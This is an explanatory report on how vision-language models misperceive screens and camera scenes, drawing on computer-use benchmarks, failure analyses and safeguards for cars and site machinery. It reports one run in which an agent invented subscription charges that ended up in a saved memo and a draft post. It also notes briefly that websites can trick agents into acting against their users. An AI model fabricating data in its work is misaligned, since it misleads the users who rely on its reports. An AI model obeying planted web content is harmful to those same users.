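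Overlapping windows are a problem of figure and ground, because the agent has to work out which window is in front and which elements belong to it. In *WinDeskGround*, Zhao, Chen and Wang (2026) assembled desktops from 585 screenshots of real windows and asked five small open models to click on a described element. The best three were right more than 75% of the time when the element was fully visible, but less than 20% of the time when only 30% to 50% of it was visible. Adding windows that didn't cover the element had little effect on these three models' accuracy.

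In one example, a model was told to click the "Like" button of a video player in the foreground, but it clicked an identical icon in the background. The models tested are older, and the test gave them a single click. An agent in real use could first bring the right window to the front, if it recognised that something was covering it.

A greyed-out button may differ from an active one only in contrast. An agent that misses the difference may click the disabled button and continue as if the click had worked. Agents can also overlook loading indicators and error messages, which *OSReward* (2026) counts as perception errors. Sometimes the control an agent is looking for isn't on the screen. On OSWorld-G, a test of grounding, NorthCUA-Pro found 91.7% of the visible targets but correctly declined to give a location for only 75.9% of the absent ones. In a real task, the agent would click on something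 else in the remaining cases.

### Grounding on dense professional screens

ScreenSpot-Pro tests grounding with 1,581 questions about screenshots of professional software, such as design and engineering programs. The NorthCUA team grouped results on the benchmark by the length of each target's shorter side. The models saw the full screenshot and could not zoom.

| Shorter side of the target | Questions | NorthCUA-Nano, 9B (%) | NorthCUA-Mini, 35B (%) | NorthCUA-Pro, 397B (%) |
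| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 16 pixels | 88 | 53.4 | 85.2 | 92.1 |
| 16 to 31 pixels | 1,079 | 72.4 | 92.1 | 92.4 |
| 32 pixels or more | 414 | 78.3 | 94.7 | 95.9 |

Small targets are harder, but the largest model still finds most of them. *Seg2Click* (2026) also found that a larger model helps most with small targets. Accuracy rose by 13.9 points for targets covering at most 0.01% of the screen, which would include the invoice checkbox, and by 4.6 points for those covering more than 0.1%.

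Icons are harder for models to find than text labels of similar size, perhaps because a model can detect an icon's shape without recognizing its function. Among targets of 16 to 31 pixels, NorthCUA-Nano found 84.6% of the text labels but 53.1% of the icons. On the professional screens in PointerBench, icons made up 38.0% of the questions but 57.3% of the failures.

Scores on PointerBench fall as tasks require more precision. Claude Opus 5 answered 98.8% of the spreadsheet questions correctly but only 63.2% of the text questions. Claude Fable 5, the best model overall, located 90.2% of words and 70.4% of single characters, but drew an accurate box around a stretch of text or a field only 56.0% of the time. No general model reached 50% when it had to place the cursor directly before, after or between particular words.

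Scores for the same model can also differ between testers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 92.7% for that model on ScreenSpot-Pro without tools, whereas the NorthCUA team measured 80.0%. OpenAI reports its best result across reasoning settings, which may explain part of the gap.

### Scores on complete tasks

OSWorld-Verified tests whether agents can complete tasks in desktop applications, and the NorthCUA team used 361 of its tasks. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 longer tasks in which later steps depend on earlier ones. Its partial score gives credit for the requirements an agent meets, even if it doesn't finish the task.

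| Model | ScreenSpot-Pro (%) | OSWorld-Verified (%) | OSWorld 2.0, fully completed (%) | OSWorld 2.0, partial score (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NorthCUA-Pro | 93.3 | 88.6 | 30.6 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 84.5 | 86.1 | 19.4 | 46.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.3 | 86.0 | 36.1 | 72.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 67.7 | 84.8 | not given | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.9 | 83.2 | 27.3 | 62.7 |

(The ScreenSpot-Pro score for Claude Fable 5 is OpenAI's figure for Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards. Test settings differ between developers.)

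The newer Claude Fable 5.1 fully completed 41.7% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks and had a partial score of 77.9%. On the tasks that work without internet access, GPT-6 Astra had a partial score of 72.6%, compared with 70.2% for Claude Opus 5.

Better grounding doesn't reliably improve results on whole tasks. The five models in the table differ by almost 26 points on ScreenSpot-Pro but by just over 5 on OSWorld-Verified. Qwen3.8-Max finds controls more accurately than GPT-5.6 Sol but fully completes fewer of the long tasks.

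### Misperception or bad planning

To find out why agents fail, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, traced 619 failed runs back to the mistake that decided each one. The runs came from six models using a simulated personal computer with up to 17 applications. The researchers attributed 36.1% of the failures to perception, more than to any other cause, but their perception category is broad and has four parts.

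| What went wrong | Category used by Hu and colleagues | Share of failed runs (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The action had no useful effect | Perception | 12.6 |
| The agent misjudged its progress | Perception | 9.7 |
| It misread the state of a page or program | Perception | 8.0 |
| It missed or misread a visible detail | Perception | 5.8 |
| It chose the wrong control | Execution | 7.3 |
| It chose the right control but the action landed elsewhere | Execution | 6.0 |
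| It typed the wrong text or value | Execution | 5.8 |
| It invented data, or misunderstood the task or its scope | Planning | 21.2 |
| It stopped too early or ran out of steps | Termination | 23.5 |

Misread states, misread details and misplaced actions add up to 19.8%. The share of visual errors could be higher, because an action with no effect may be a click on a greyed-out button. Three weaker open models produced 482 of the 619 runs, so the shares may not apply to the best agents.

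Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CUADebug*, found a larger role for planning. Of 204 failed OSWorld runs by older models, mostly Claude 4.5 Sonnet, they attributed 110 to errors in reasoning and control, such as breaking a constraint or losing track of a subgoal. The other 94 include errors in perception and grounding, as well as faults in the test environment. In *Plover* (2026), which let users correct an agent's plan as it worked, perception errors occurred in 7 of the 26 runs that had problems, and misdirected clicks in 5.

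Telling these causes apart depends partly on what the agent writes. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) counts a miss as a grounding error only if the model's reasoning named the right target. An agent that ticks the eighth invoice because it miscounted can also look like one that misunderstood which invoices to delete.

### Why agents succeed despite weak perception

Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 all scored below 60% on PerceptionBench, yet each completed more than 83% of the tasks on OSWorld-Verified. One possible reason is that many agents don't rely on the screenshot alone. NorthCUA's web agents also receive a text description of the page's elements, which can list every row and mark a button as disabled, so the agent doesn't have to judge the button's state from its shade of grey. Zhao and colleagues caution that this information is often incomplete or missing, particularly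 in older software. Most of the agents that Hu and colleagues tested could also use a command line, which can count the files in a folder exactly.

Text can't be the whole explanation, because NorthCUA's desktop agents work from screenshots and still have the highest score in the table. Ordinary screens are also easier to interpret than perception tests. Designers make controls easy to find, label many of them in words and put them in familiar places, unlike the makers of a hidden-image CAPTCHA. Many programs display the number of selected items, so an agent can read it instead of counting. The agent also doesn't need to know exactly where a 100-pixel-wide button ends, because a click anywhere inside it works.

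Zooming helps with the smaller controls. *RankGround* (2026) notes that screen elements often occupy only a few pixels after resizing, and lists several methods that recover the detail by looking again at part of the screen. Yao and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B on ScreenSpot-Pro, where it scored 63.4% from the full picture. Crops chosen by a trained model raised this to 68.8% at their original size and to 81.2% when enlarged. Supplying only the positions of the crops, with no images, gave 70.6%, so part of the gain came from being told where to look.

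The loop also lets an agent correct mistakes, since a new screenshot can show that a menu failed to open. Suppose a task takes ten clicks and the agent gets each one right 67.7% of the time, Kimi K3's score on ScreenSpot-Pro. Without corrections, it would complete only 0.677¹⁰, or 2%, of tasks. If it noticed every miss and retried once with the same chance of success, each step would succeed 89.6% of the time and the whole task 33% of the time. Kimi K3 scores 84.8% on OSWorld-Verified, so real tasks must also contain many easier clicks.

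Agents recover much less often from mistakes that leave the screen looking normal. Hu and colleagues restored the computer to various points after the decisive mistake in a failed run and had the same model continue. GPT 5.5 recovered in 21.7% of these cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 23.7%. The agents kept only their 20 most recent screenshots, and no model recovered when it resumed 25 steps after the mistake. These rates underestimate how often agents correct themselves in general, because the researchers tested only mistakes that a model had not undone, on tasks it had failed three times.

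When the models recovered immediately after a mistake, it was usually a slip such as a wrong click, whose effect is easy to see. When the researchers told the models that there was an earlier error, without saying where, immediate recoveries rose from 48 to 63. Thirteen of the 15 additional recoveries involved perception errors. The models could therefore sometimes read the screen correctly, but needed a prompt to recheck it.

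### Training on screens and testing on photographs

Screens are a convenient source of training data for perception because a program that draws a page also has the exact position of every button. In an October 2026 study, Yao and colleagues had a language model write the code for artificial pages and trained VLMs to find elements on them, using crops. This training improved Qwen3.8-27B's counting on PerceptionBench.

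The training had two stages. The model first imitated about 10,000 successful searches by the larger Qwen3.8-Max. It then practised by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for the final click and for useful crops along the way. If *R*ⱼ is the region of the *j*th crop, *B* the target's box and *K* the number of crops, the main reward for cropping is

$$R_{\text{crop}} = \max_j \text{IoU}(R_j, B) - P - 0.05K$$

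where *P* is a penalty for repeating a crop or ending with a worse one than the first. The reward can't fall below zero, and the model receives it only if the final click is correct.

This formula gives little credit for finding small targets. A single 64-by-64-pixel crop around a 16-pixel checkbox has an IoU of 1/16, so the reward is 0.0625 − 0.05, or about 0.01. The researchers therefore added a bonus of 0.2 when a crop contains the centre of a small target.

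The untrained model seems to have answered PerceptionBench without crops, so the fairest comparison is between the two training stages, which both used them. Reinforcement learning added 7.1 points overall and 7.9 on counting but did not improve depth perception. With an older model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the second stage also added 2 to 3 points on tests with high-resolution photographs and charts.

Rewarding only correct clicks in the right format raised the older model's ScreenSpot-Pro score from 78.6% to 79.2%, while its PerceptionBench score fell from 42.1% to 40.9%. With the rewards for cropping and consistent reasoning added, the scores were 80.4% and 45.1%, so practice at clicking isn't enough to improve perception elsewhere. Since the vision encoder stayed fixed, the models seem to have learned where to look and how to use what they found, not how to extract finer detail from the same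 picture. Training another copy in the same way on ordinary photographs would show whether screenshots have any advantage besides being easy to label.

### Before an action that can't be undone

If an agent ticks eight invoices instead of seven, it can still untick one. Once it has permanently deleted them, a new screenshot may reveal the mistake, but the agent can't recover the extra invoice. Restoring the machine to an earlier state can't reverse payments or sent messages, because they have effects outside the computer.

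An agent can also make a mistake long before the action that causes harm. In one run that Hu and colleagues describe, an agent auditing subscriptions skipped seven real automatic payments and invented charges instead. About 50 steps later, the false figures were in a saved memo and in a draft post for a professional network, which someone could still correct before publishing it. The agent made up the charges rather than misreading them, but a misread amount could spread in the same way.

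The safest approach is to make the action reversible, for example by moving invoices to a recycle bin or saving a message as a draft. Where that isn't possible, the agent should check the screen before the final click. NorthCUA can issue several actions in one response, which saves time, but the model then can't check the result of each action before choosing the next. Ticking the invoices and pressing "Delete" should therefore never be in the same batch.

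At this point, a fresh, enlarged view of the list can reveal a wrongly ticked row. Reading the selected invoice numbers from the page structure or the program's own records is better still, because ordinary code can compare them with the expired invoices. This check is also less likely to repeat the model's visual mistake than a second look at the same screenshot. If no such text is available, another model can check the action. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026) trains one to catch near-miss clicks, ignored loading signs and tasks the agent wrongly treats as finished.

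Asking the user for confirmation helps only if the request shows what the program will act on. An agent that miscounts the selected invoices as seven will ask "Delete these seven invoices?", and the user may agree. The request should instead list the invoices actually selected in the program. For a payment, it should show the recipient and amount from the form, and for a message, the final text and the addresses.

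OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra waits for the user's input on consequential decisions. OpenAI's Auto-review system can also block an agent's actions. On the company's internal test of computer-use safety, adding Auto-review lowered the rate of bad outcomes from 22.0% to 4.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 2.4% to 1.8% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI doesn't break these results down by cause, so they don't show how many of the bad outcomes began with a misread screen. Agents also need defences beyond accurate perception, because websites can display content designed to trick them into acting against their users.

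## Agents that act from camera images

An agent that works from camera images has no page structure to check its view against, and it can't undo a collision. The effect of a VLM's visual errors depends on what else supplies information about the scene. Some designs have the VLM choose the action directly from the images, while others use detectors, depth cameras or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to locate objects and use the VLM only to interpret the scene.

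| Setting | If the VLM decides alone | If other sensors locate the objects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car | The car may not brake for a pedestrian the VLM misses | Lidar or radar can still trigger braking |
| Robot arm | The arm may hit a bowl whose edge the VLM misplaces | A depth camera supplies the bowl's position, but the VLM may pick the wrong bowl |
| Site monitor | A machine may start while someone is behind it | A laser scanner can keep the machine stopped |

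Waymo's driverless cars locate objects with lidar and radar as well as cameras. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an encoder that combines data from all three and outputs the objects around the car. A VLM trained using Google's Gemini interprets the scene from the camera images. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lanes are clear, the VLM can signal that the car should take another route. A decoder uses both outputs to plan the car's path, and a separate layer checks the path.

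One reason for this split is speed. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov gives the example of an object appearing from behind a parked car, where "milliseconds really matter". In August, Waymo (2026) still described using sensor fusion for real-time control and VLMs for slower reasoning. NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software takes a related approach, pairing a model that turns images and language into driving actions with a separate, safety-certified system for perception and planning.

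A VLM's mistake can still affect a Waymo car because the decoder uses the VLM's output, and the companies don't say in their descriptions how often the other components catch such mistakes. But most of the tests below give a VLM only pictures and questions, so their results apply most directly to a car in which the VLM decides alone. They can't be used to estimate how often a car with lidar and a separate planner would hit someone.

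### Driving questions with damaged or missing pictures

In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) introduced DriveBench, a set of 20,498 questions about street scenes. They tested 12 VLMs from 2024 or earlier on clean pictures, pictures degraded in 15 ways (such as by fog, darkness or water on the lens), and completely black pictures. Some questions are about how a particular object is moving and offer three answers, so guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

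| | Clean picture (% correct) | Black picture (% correct) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 93.3 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0 | 56.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0 | 23.5 |

GPT-4o did as well without the picture as with it. Xie and colleagues attribute this to general knowledge and to hints in the questions, which state which camera took the picture and where the object appears in it. For instance, a car in the middle of the front camera's view is probably going straight ahead. GPT-4o's score of 59.0% is therefore poor evidence that it can see how other vehicles move. The equal scores don't prove that it ignored the clean pictures, though, since it may have answered different questions correctly each time.

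Qwen2-VL-72B scored below chance on black pictures, which may be a good sign. The model may have declined to answer some of the questions, which is the right response when there is nothing to see. A test that reports only accuracy can't distinguish declining to answer from answering wrongly.

Damaging the pictures made people much less accurate but barely changed the accuracy of most models. A model that makes little use of a picture also loses little when the picture is damaged, so this stability does not show that the models are robust. When the question mentioned the damage, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 13 points for dark pictures and for failed cameras, and models expressed more uncertainty. Some models can also recognise damage without acting on it. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 identified motion-related damage 79.8% of the time when asked, but kept answering "going ahead" to questions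 about movement whatever the picture showed.

In *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, Cheng and Li (2026) altered street photographs by blurring them, darkening them, or covering 8% to 25% of each one. They then asked VLMs whether it was safe to proceed. They report that the models invented objects, left out pedestrians and traffic signs, and gave inconsistent safety judgments. They also ran a segmentation program, which labels every pixel, and argue that its scores are a poor guide to the VLMs' reliability.

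The VLMs never received the program's output, however, so the study doesn't show how a VLM behaves when a detector supplies the objects. In the darkest pictures, the segmentation score fell from 77 to 26 out of 100, which shows that a separate program is little protection if it depends on the same camera. Cheng and Li also counted noncommittal answers as failures, although "I can't tell" may be the safest answer when a quarter of the view is missing.

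### Road users hidden from the car

A driving system doesn't need to find every hidden road user, only those that should change what the car does. Chahe, Naes and colleagues (2026), in *What's Hidden Matters*, measured this with a planner that predicts a probability for each of the car's future positions. They ran it once with all road users and once with only the visible ones, and compared the predictions:

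$$\text{PKL}(V) = \sum_{\Delta} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid A)\,\|\,p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid V)\big)$$

$$\text{Gain}(h) = \text{PKL}(V) - \text{PKL}(V \cup \{h\})$$

*A* is the set of all road users, *V* the visible ones, and *x* the car's position a time Δ from now. *D*KL measures how much two probability distributions differ. The gain for a hidden road user *h* is how much closer the plan gets to the fully informed one when *h* is added. A truck about to pull out from behind another vehicle has a high gain, and a parked car in a side street has almost none.

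The researchers treated a road user as hidden if less than 40% of it was visible. They chose 250 test scenes in which hidden road users mattered most, and gave VLMs three sets of images from six cameras, spanning two seconds. The models had to identify the most important hidden road user, what was blocking it, its direction and its priority, among other things. Without fine-tuning, the best model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, averaged 44.0% across seven such judgments. After fine-tuning, the best was InternVL3.5-14B, with 59.4%. GPT-5 wrote the reference answers using the hidden road user's true type and location, so the scores partly measure agreement with GPT-5.

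Some fine-tuned scores are also close to what a model would get by always giving the same answer. Several models have exactly 54.8% accuracy on priority, and their F1 score matches that of always choosing the most common level. The fine-tuned InternVL3.5-14B reached 55.6% accuracy on priority, and it chose the correct direction from eight options 49.6% of the time. A driver or planner relying on it could therefore watch the wrong side even when it correctly reports that a truck is hidden nearby.

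Roadside sensors can cover places that a car's own sensors can't. *D2-V2X* (Richard, Varghese and colleagues, 2026) tested this at one intersection with Qwen3-VL-8B, using objects hidden from the car's camera but present in the combined lidar data from the car and the roadside.

| Version of Qwen3-VL-8B | Hidden objects found (%) | Found and placed within 10 metres (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without special training | 0 | 0 |
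| Fine-tuned, car's own sensors | 16 | 8 |
| Fine-tuned, roadside sensors added | 24 | 11 |

The fine-tuned model still missed about three-quarters of the hidden objects, although the combined lidar data contained them. These percentages also don't count false alarms. Part of the problem may be that the system compresses the lidar data into 1,024 tokens before the VLM receives it. A lidar detector could avoid this compression by passing a list of objects to the planner. Richard and colleagues used part of such a detector to prepare the tokens, but they didn't test how many hidden objects the complete detector would find.

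Detectors that work from camera images miss people too. In a street photograph shown by Arib and colleagues, CountGD counts the visible person but not a second, hidden person. CountOCC counts both, but its estimates aren't proof that a hidden area is empty.

### What video adds and what it costs

Video can reveal objects that no single picture shows. As a camera moves sideways, the space behind a parked van comes into view. Motion also helps separate figure from ground, because the parts of one object usually move together. A worker in a dark jacket may be almost invisible against a dark wall until the worker starts walking. A robot arm with a camera on its wrist can move the camera to another side or lift the box that hides a mug, but a fixed site camera can reveal hidden objects only when something in the scene moves.

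One drawback of using several frames is that the model sees each in less detail. If each image token covers 32 by 32 pixels, a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels takes about 2,040 tokens. Suppose a monitor can use only 4,096 tokens for ten frames. Each frame then gets about 410 tokens, and each token covers a square about 71 pixels wide in the original. A distant worker 40 pixels wide then spans 0.56 tokens instead of 1.25.

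The model also has to recognise the same object in different frames. If a worker leaves the picture and returns ten seconds later, a monitor that adds up the people in each frame counts that worker twice. A monitor that treats everyone it detects as the same person will miss a second worker in a similar jacket.

CountVideoBench, the test with identical cubes and spheres, measures this ability with 5 to 50 objects per video. The objects stay still while the camera turns, and at least one object leaves the frame in 83% of the videos. Models receive ten frames from each five-second video. Because the camera stays in one position, the videos never show what is behind an object, so the benchmark tests the difficulties of video but not its main advantages.

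Chapus and colleagues also gave 104 of the videos to 20 people, who saw the same ten frames and could take as long as they liked. The participants were right 90.8% of the time, compared with 26.9% for the best models on those videos. GPT-5.4 was right for 95% of all the videos with five objects but only 7% of those with 20. Still, 70.5% of its answers were within 10% of the true number. That might be accurate enough to estimate the size of a crowd, but not to confirm that all 20 workers have left a building.

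Models did not reliably decline to answer when they were likely to be wrong. GPT-5.4 answered every question. LLaVA-Video-72B answered only 2% of the questions about 50 objects, and none of those answers was correct.

It is unclear how many of the errors come from objects leaving the frame. Comparing the videos in which this happens with the 17% in which every object stays in view would help answer that. At real sites, people move and block one another from view, which makes counting harder, but they look less alike than the identical cubes in these videos, which makes it easier to avoid counting someone twice.

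### When three views are no better than one

Suppose a monitor has to keep a machine stopped while anyone is near it, and it misses a person in 1 of 20 views. The site installs three cameras, and the machine stops if any of them shows a person. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three views miss the person is

$$\frac{1}{20} \times \frac{1}{20} \times \frac{1}{20} = \frac{1}{8{,}000}$$

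If all three views have the same error, perhaps because the person is behind the same pallet in each, the system still misses the person 1 time in 20.

Most real systems would fall somewhere in between. Let *s* be the chance that something hides the person from every camera, and *q* the chance that any one view misses a person when nothing does. The chance that all *n* views miss is then

$$P = s + (1-s)\,q^n$$

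Suppose a shared blind spot makes every camera miss the same 1 person in 50, and each camera independently misses about 3.1% of the others. A single view then misses 1 person in 20. Three views together miss slightly more than 1 in 50, which is 160 times as often as if all their errors were independent. A fourth camera with the same blind spot would hardly help, because it would miss the same people.

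The miss rate also depends on how the system combines the views. If the machine stops whenever any of three independent views shows a person, the system misses 1 person in 8,000. If at least two views must show the person, it misses about 1 in 138. Stopping on any one view is safer but causes more false alarms. If each view has a false alarm 1% of the time, the three together have one about 3% of the time.

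In CountVideoBench, the 20 people made different mistakes, so their most common answer was correct for all 104 videos. A vote among models would not have worked as well, because they failed on some of the same counts. None of InternVL2.5-8B, LLaVA-Video-7B and NVILA-15B ever gave the right answer for eight of the true counts, including 21, 29 and 42, under any of three wordings of the question.

Running a second VLM on the same picture, or rewording the question, is therefore weak protection. A rotated copy can produce different mistakes, as it did for diagrams, but revealing someone hidden behind a pallet takes another viewpoint, such as a camera on the other side. In the dark, lidar has an advantage over another ordinary camera because it supplies its own light, although the pallet blocks both.

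The site should test how often the three views fail together before relying on them. If each view misses 1 person in 20 and the failures are independent, all three would miss the person about once in 10,000 tests with a person present. If all three miss the person 200 times, they share a blind spot that the site should identify.

### Acting when the view is blocked

An agent should not treat "no person is visible" as "no person is there." A site monitor needs at least three possible outputs: a person is present, the area is clear, or the view is insufficient. The machine should run only when the monitor reports that the area is clear. VLMs often answer questions that a picture can't settle, so a separate check on the cameras and the visible area should be able to report an insufficient view.

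A car can't always stop whenever a parked van blocks part of the street, but it can slow down enough to stop before reaching the hidden area. At speed *v*, with a delay *t* before braking and a deceleration *a*, the stopping distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

If the end of the van is 12 metres ahead and the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the car can stop in time from up to 34 km/h with a half-second delay, or 27 km/h with a one-second delay. Chahe and colleagues suggest running a VLM alongside the main system two to five times a second. At the slower rate, its latest output can be half a second old, so a faster system should control emergency braking.

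As the car gets closer to the van, the safe speed keeps falling. Planners that treat all hidden space as occupied can therefore drive so cautiously that they block traffic, a problem Chahe and colleagues call "freezing". Other planners move the car forward slowly until it has a better view. A VLM could help by detecting signs of danger, such as a ball rolling out from behind the van. But it should only be able to make the car more cautious, because the absence of such signs doesn't show that the hidden area is empty.

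Sunlight, fog and dust can also block a camera's view. According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays the American site Electrek, the US road-safety regulator was investigating in July nine crashes that happened in these conditions. All involved Tesla's camera-based driving system, and one was fatal. The investigation covers about 3.2 million cars. The report doesn't mention a VLM or attribute any of the crashes to a miscount or a person hidden behind an object, so it is evidence only about poor visibility.

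The regulator is also examining Tesla's 2024 change to its degraded-performance alert, which went from red to yellow and lost its sound. If a system hands control to a person when its cameras can't see, the person has to notice the alert in time. A car should therefore start slowing down when its view becomes insufficient, without waiting for the driver to respond. A machine on a site can stay off until another sensor covers the blocked area or someone checks it.
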